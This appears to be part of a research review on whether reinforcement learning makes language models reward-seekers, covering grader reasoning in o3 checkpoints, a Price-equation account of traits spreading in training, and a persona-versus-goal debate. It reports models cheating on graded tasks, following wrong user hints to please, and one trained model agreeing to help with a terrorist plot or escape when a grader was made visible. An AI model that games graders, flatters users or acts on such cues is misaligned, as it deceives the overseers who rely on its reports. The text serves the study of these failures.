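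The experiment has limits. The upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, the fine-tuning didn't always make the model recall the new facts, and some feature of the documents might have biased the results towards one party. These checkpoints also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

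The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. This is one small project, and the null result could mean that the method worked less well on that model. But Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines lost about two thirds of their variety, most of it before the reinforcement learning stage. If the result holds up, severe collapse can occur without any measurable rise in reward-seeking.

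### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

Developers don't set out to reward promise-breaking or thinking about graders, so why would these become more common? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under natural selection. Let s be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

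change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when training raises the probability of replies with the trait more than that of other replies. Suppose 40% of a model's replies reason about the grader, and 75% of those replies are correct, compared with 50% of the others. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct reply by 1.1 and of every wrong reply by 0.85. The share of replies that reason about the grader rises from 40% to 41.5%, although the reward depends only on correctness. If both groups had been equally accurate, their shares would have stayed the same.

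Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. In runs where the hints were correct at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint too. Following hints had gone together with being right, so the reward favored it, though to an observer the model would seem to want to please the user.

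The equation closely matched the measured changes. But it holds for any change in probabilities, and calculating ω requires the updated model, so it can account for a trait's spread only after the fact. It also applies as much to stock phrases as to reward-seeking. If answers that open with a certain phrase score a little better, the phrase will spread and the answers will grow more alike. According to Redwood Research's account of selection in training, a cognitive pattern gains "to the extent that it leads to behaviors that cause its selection", and patterns that were likely at the start have an advantage. Collapse therefore shows that training favored some pattern, but little about which one.

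*Physics of RL* hypothesises that training on more varied tasks can favour reward-seeking. In its toy model, a system can approach each task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a skill specific to the task. Both approaches improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. If reasoning about the reward scores better on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it can take over given enough variety, even if it is very rare at first. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that practising the specific skills never improves reasoning about the reward. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because they follow one run over time and don't compare narrow with varied training.

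Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to study such questions more rigorously. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

### The model's goal or a character's?

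Supporters of the persona view can accept all of these results. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 to predict a character who tries to please graders, much as the simulator in janus's example simulates a scheming villain without scheming itself. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* defines a model's motivations as mostly the internal features it uses to simulate personas. Redwood Research defines a motivation as a description of a model's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without any claim about the mechanism. On either definition, a model can predict and pursue goals at once, so the argument's last step, from pursuing goals to not predicting, doesn't follow.

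The difference could still matter, because a goal that belongs to a character might disappear when the model plays someone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

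Astral Codex Ten describes this as a separate personality for graded tasks. But a single-minded reward-seeker would behave in much the same way, since it has nothing to gain where nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model could seek a grader's approval in a coding task and still predict the next word of a web page without any further goal. Measuring the grader gap while pushing a model away from the Assistant end of its axis would help show whether the goal belongs to the character or to the model. If it belongs to the character, it should fade as the character does.
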